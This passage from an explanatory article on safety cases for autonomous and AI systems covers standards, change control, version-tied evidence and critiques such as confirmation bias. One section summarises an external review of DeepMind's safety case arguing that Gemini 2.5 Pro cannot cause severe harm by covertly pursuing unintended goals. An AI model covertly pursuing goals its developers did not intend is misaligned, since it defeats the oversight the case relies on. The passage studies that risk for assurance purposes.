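| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Requires a safety case, independent assessment and safety indicators measured in use; prescribes no particular technology |
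| Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Second concept paper, 2024 | Asks for evidence on data, training and verification; provides for extra mitigation where that evidence falls short |
| SAE ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft | Draft | Sets out a development process for learned components that do not change in service |
| Change-control plans of the FDA, the US medical-device regulator | Final guidance, December 2024 | The maker describes planned changes, how it will test them and their risks; changes within an authorised plan need no new submission |

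A monitor written as ordinary code fits these documents more easily than a trained rule does, because IEC 61508 already has methods for such code. If the sensor that feeds the monitor contains a learned component, the developers also need the newer documents.

### Who needs to see what, and when

Developers need the hazard analysis and the approved rule before they collect data, because both determine what the data must contain. Borg and colleagues built a prototype first and could still use what they learned from it, but they caution that safety can rarely be added to a complex system afterwards.

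Assessors should see the requirements, the test plan and the pass marks before any results exist. Otherwise a developer could raise a limit from 1 to 3 percent without anyone noticing. Before release, assessors need the whole case, including failed test runs and unresolved doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers also obtain a statement of the decision the case is meant to support, a model of the system, a description of where people will use it, and a justified period of validity. Google DeepMind's case concerns a language model, but these recommendations apply equally to a safety case for a car.

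A regulator needs the main claims, the limits on use and the assessor's findings before it authorises the system. After an incident, it also needs the intervention logs and the exact versions of the model, rule and settings that were running. Before the first journey, operators have to know the limits, the fallback and which settings they may change. They also need a list of warning signs for which they must stop the service, and notice of every update.

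| Change | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed model | All tests that include the model; the exhaustive test of separate monitor code can stand |
| New wording of the rule | Approval, checks for conflicts, monitor tests and trigger cases; training too, if the model learned the old wording |
| New setting, such as a threshold or assumed braking value | Every result that used the old value |
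| New sensor or computer | Trigger detection, timing and independence |
| New streets, season or group of users | Data coverage, trigger detection and the violation bound |
| Accident or near miss | The hazard analysis and every claim the event contradicts |

Settings are easy to overlook because changing one doesn't change the model. SMIRK counts an object as a pedestrian when its detector's confidence reaches 0.448, a value the team chose to limit false detections. If an engineer raised this threshold to 0.6 to further reduce false braking, the system would also miss more pedestrians. SMIRK's published test results would then no longer apply to the system.

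### Keeping evidence tied to model versions

A company that updates its model every week cannot rewrite 34 documents each time. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, software that keeps the safety case up to date. It stores each result as a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. The evidence field contains a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. If somebody replaces the model, the new file's hash does not match the recorded one, so the old result cannot be mistaken for a result for the new version.

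Each record points to the records it depends on. When a file changes, the software rechecks every record that depends on it and no others. For the pedestrian rule, retraining the sensor network would invalidate the detection rate, the residual violation rate and the main claim, but not the exhaustive test of the monitor's code.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. An update adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software calculates the collection's new accuracy as (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 0.92. Later, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. The policy requires a rate below 3 percent and an automatic return to the previous version above 4 percent, so the software alerts the engineers and restores that version.

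A safety case needs to justify each formula it uses to combine results. Averaging is wrong for a safety rule, because good results by day can hide poor ones at night. The lower of two models' robustness scores can also be too optimistic, although Zhao suggests it as a conservative estimate for the pair when the models vote. If the models score 0.8 and 0.6, fail on different inputs, and must both be right for the result to be correct, the pair scores only 0.4.

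The chatbot is an illustration, and Zhao reports no measurements from a working product. The hash is still useful, and a developer can adopt it without the rest of the framework. It proves which file somebody tested, but not that the test was good. Zhao proposes requiring a digitally signed expert review before release for judgements that software cannot make, such as whether a formula matches the law.

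### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they start from the conclusion that it is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlooking evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among her main criticisms, along with attempts to provide assurance only after the fact. Hobbs cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

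Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety" that had replaced real safety.

Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement that has attracted a lot of attention. The comparison cannot show that the safety cases caused the accidents, since an industry may adopt safety cases because its work is dangerous.

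Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms of them, such as the claim that developers only ever write the case at the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

One reply is independent review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The case was meant to show that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so.

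The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. Knight's losses fall below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to put the premise in doubt.

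The reviewers also found that the case did not define "severe harm" or describe the system in enough detail. The review took about four person-months and needed little help from the developer, which suggests that outside review is practical. However, this is only one review, and the reviewers assessed their own method without comparing it with another. SMIRK's case had a separate verification team, yet the published version still applies a 3 percent limit to a 1 percent requirement.

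Another reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the case. In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason why an argument might be wrong. The outside reviewers searched every step of Google DeepMind's argument for defeaters and listed them, then built three arguments for the opposite conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and how serious it would be. If the developers later dismiss the defeater, they add their reason so that a reviewer can check it. The paper warns that teams can make a case look more rigorous than it is by filling it with superficial defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

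For the pedestrian rule, a useful record might read "the monitor rejects people whose clothing is missing from the training data". The developers could not dismiss it by citing an average miss rate of 3.2 percent. They would have to test the monitor on people in work clothes, uniforms and costumes, and report the results for each group separately.

Nobody knows how much such measures reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that every safety activity raises the questions of whether it works and whether it is worth its cost, and that for most activities nobody has answered them.
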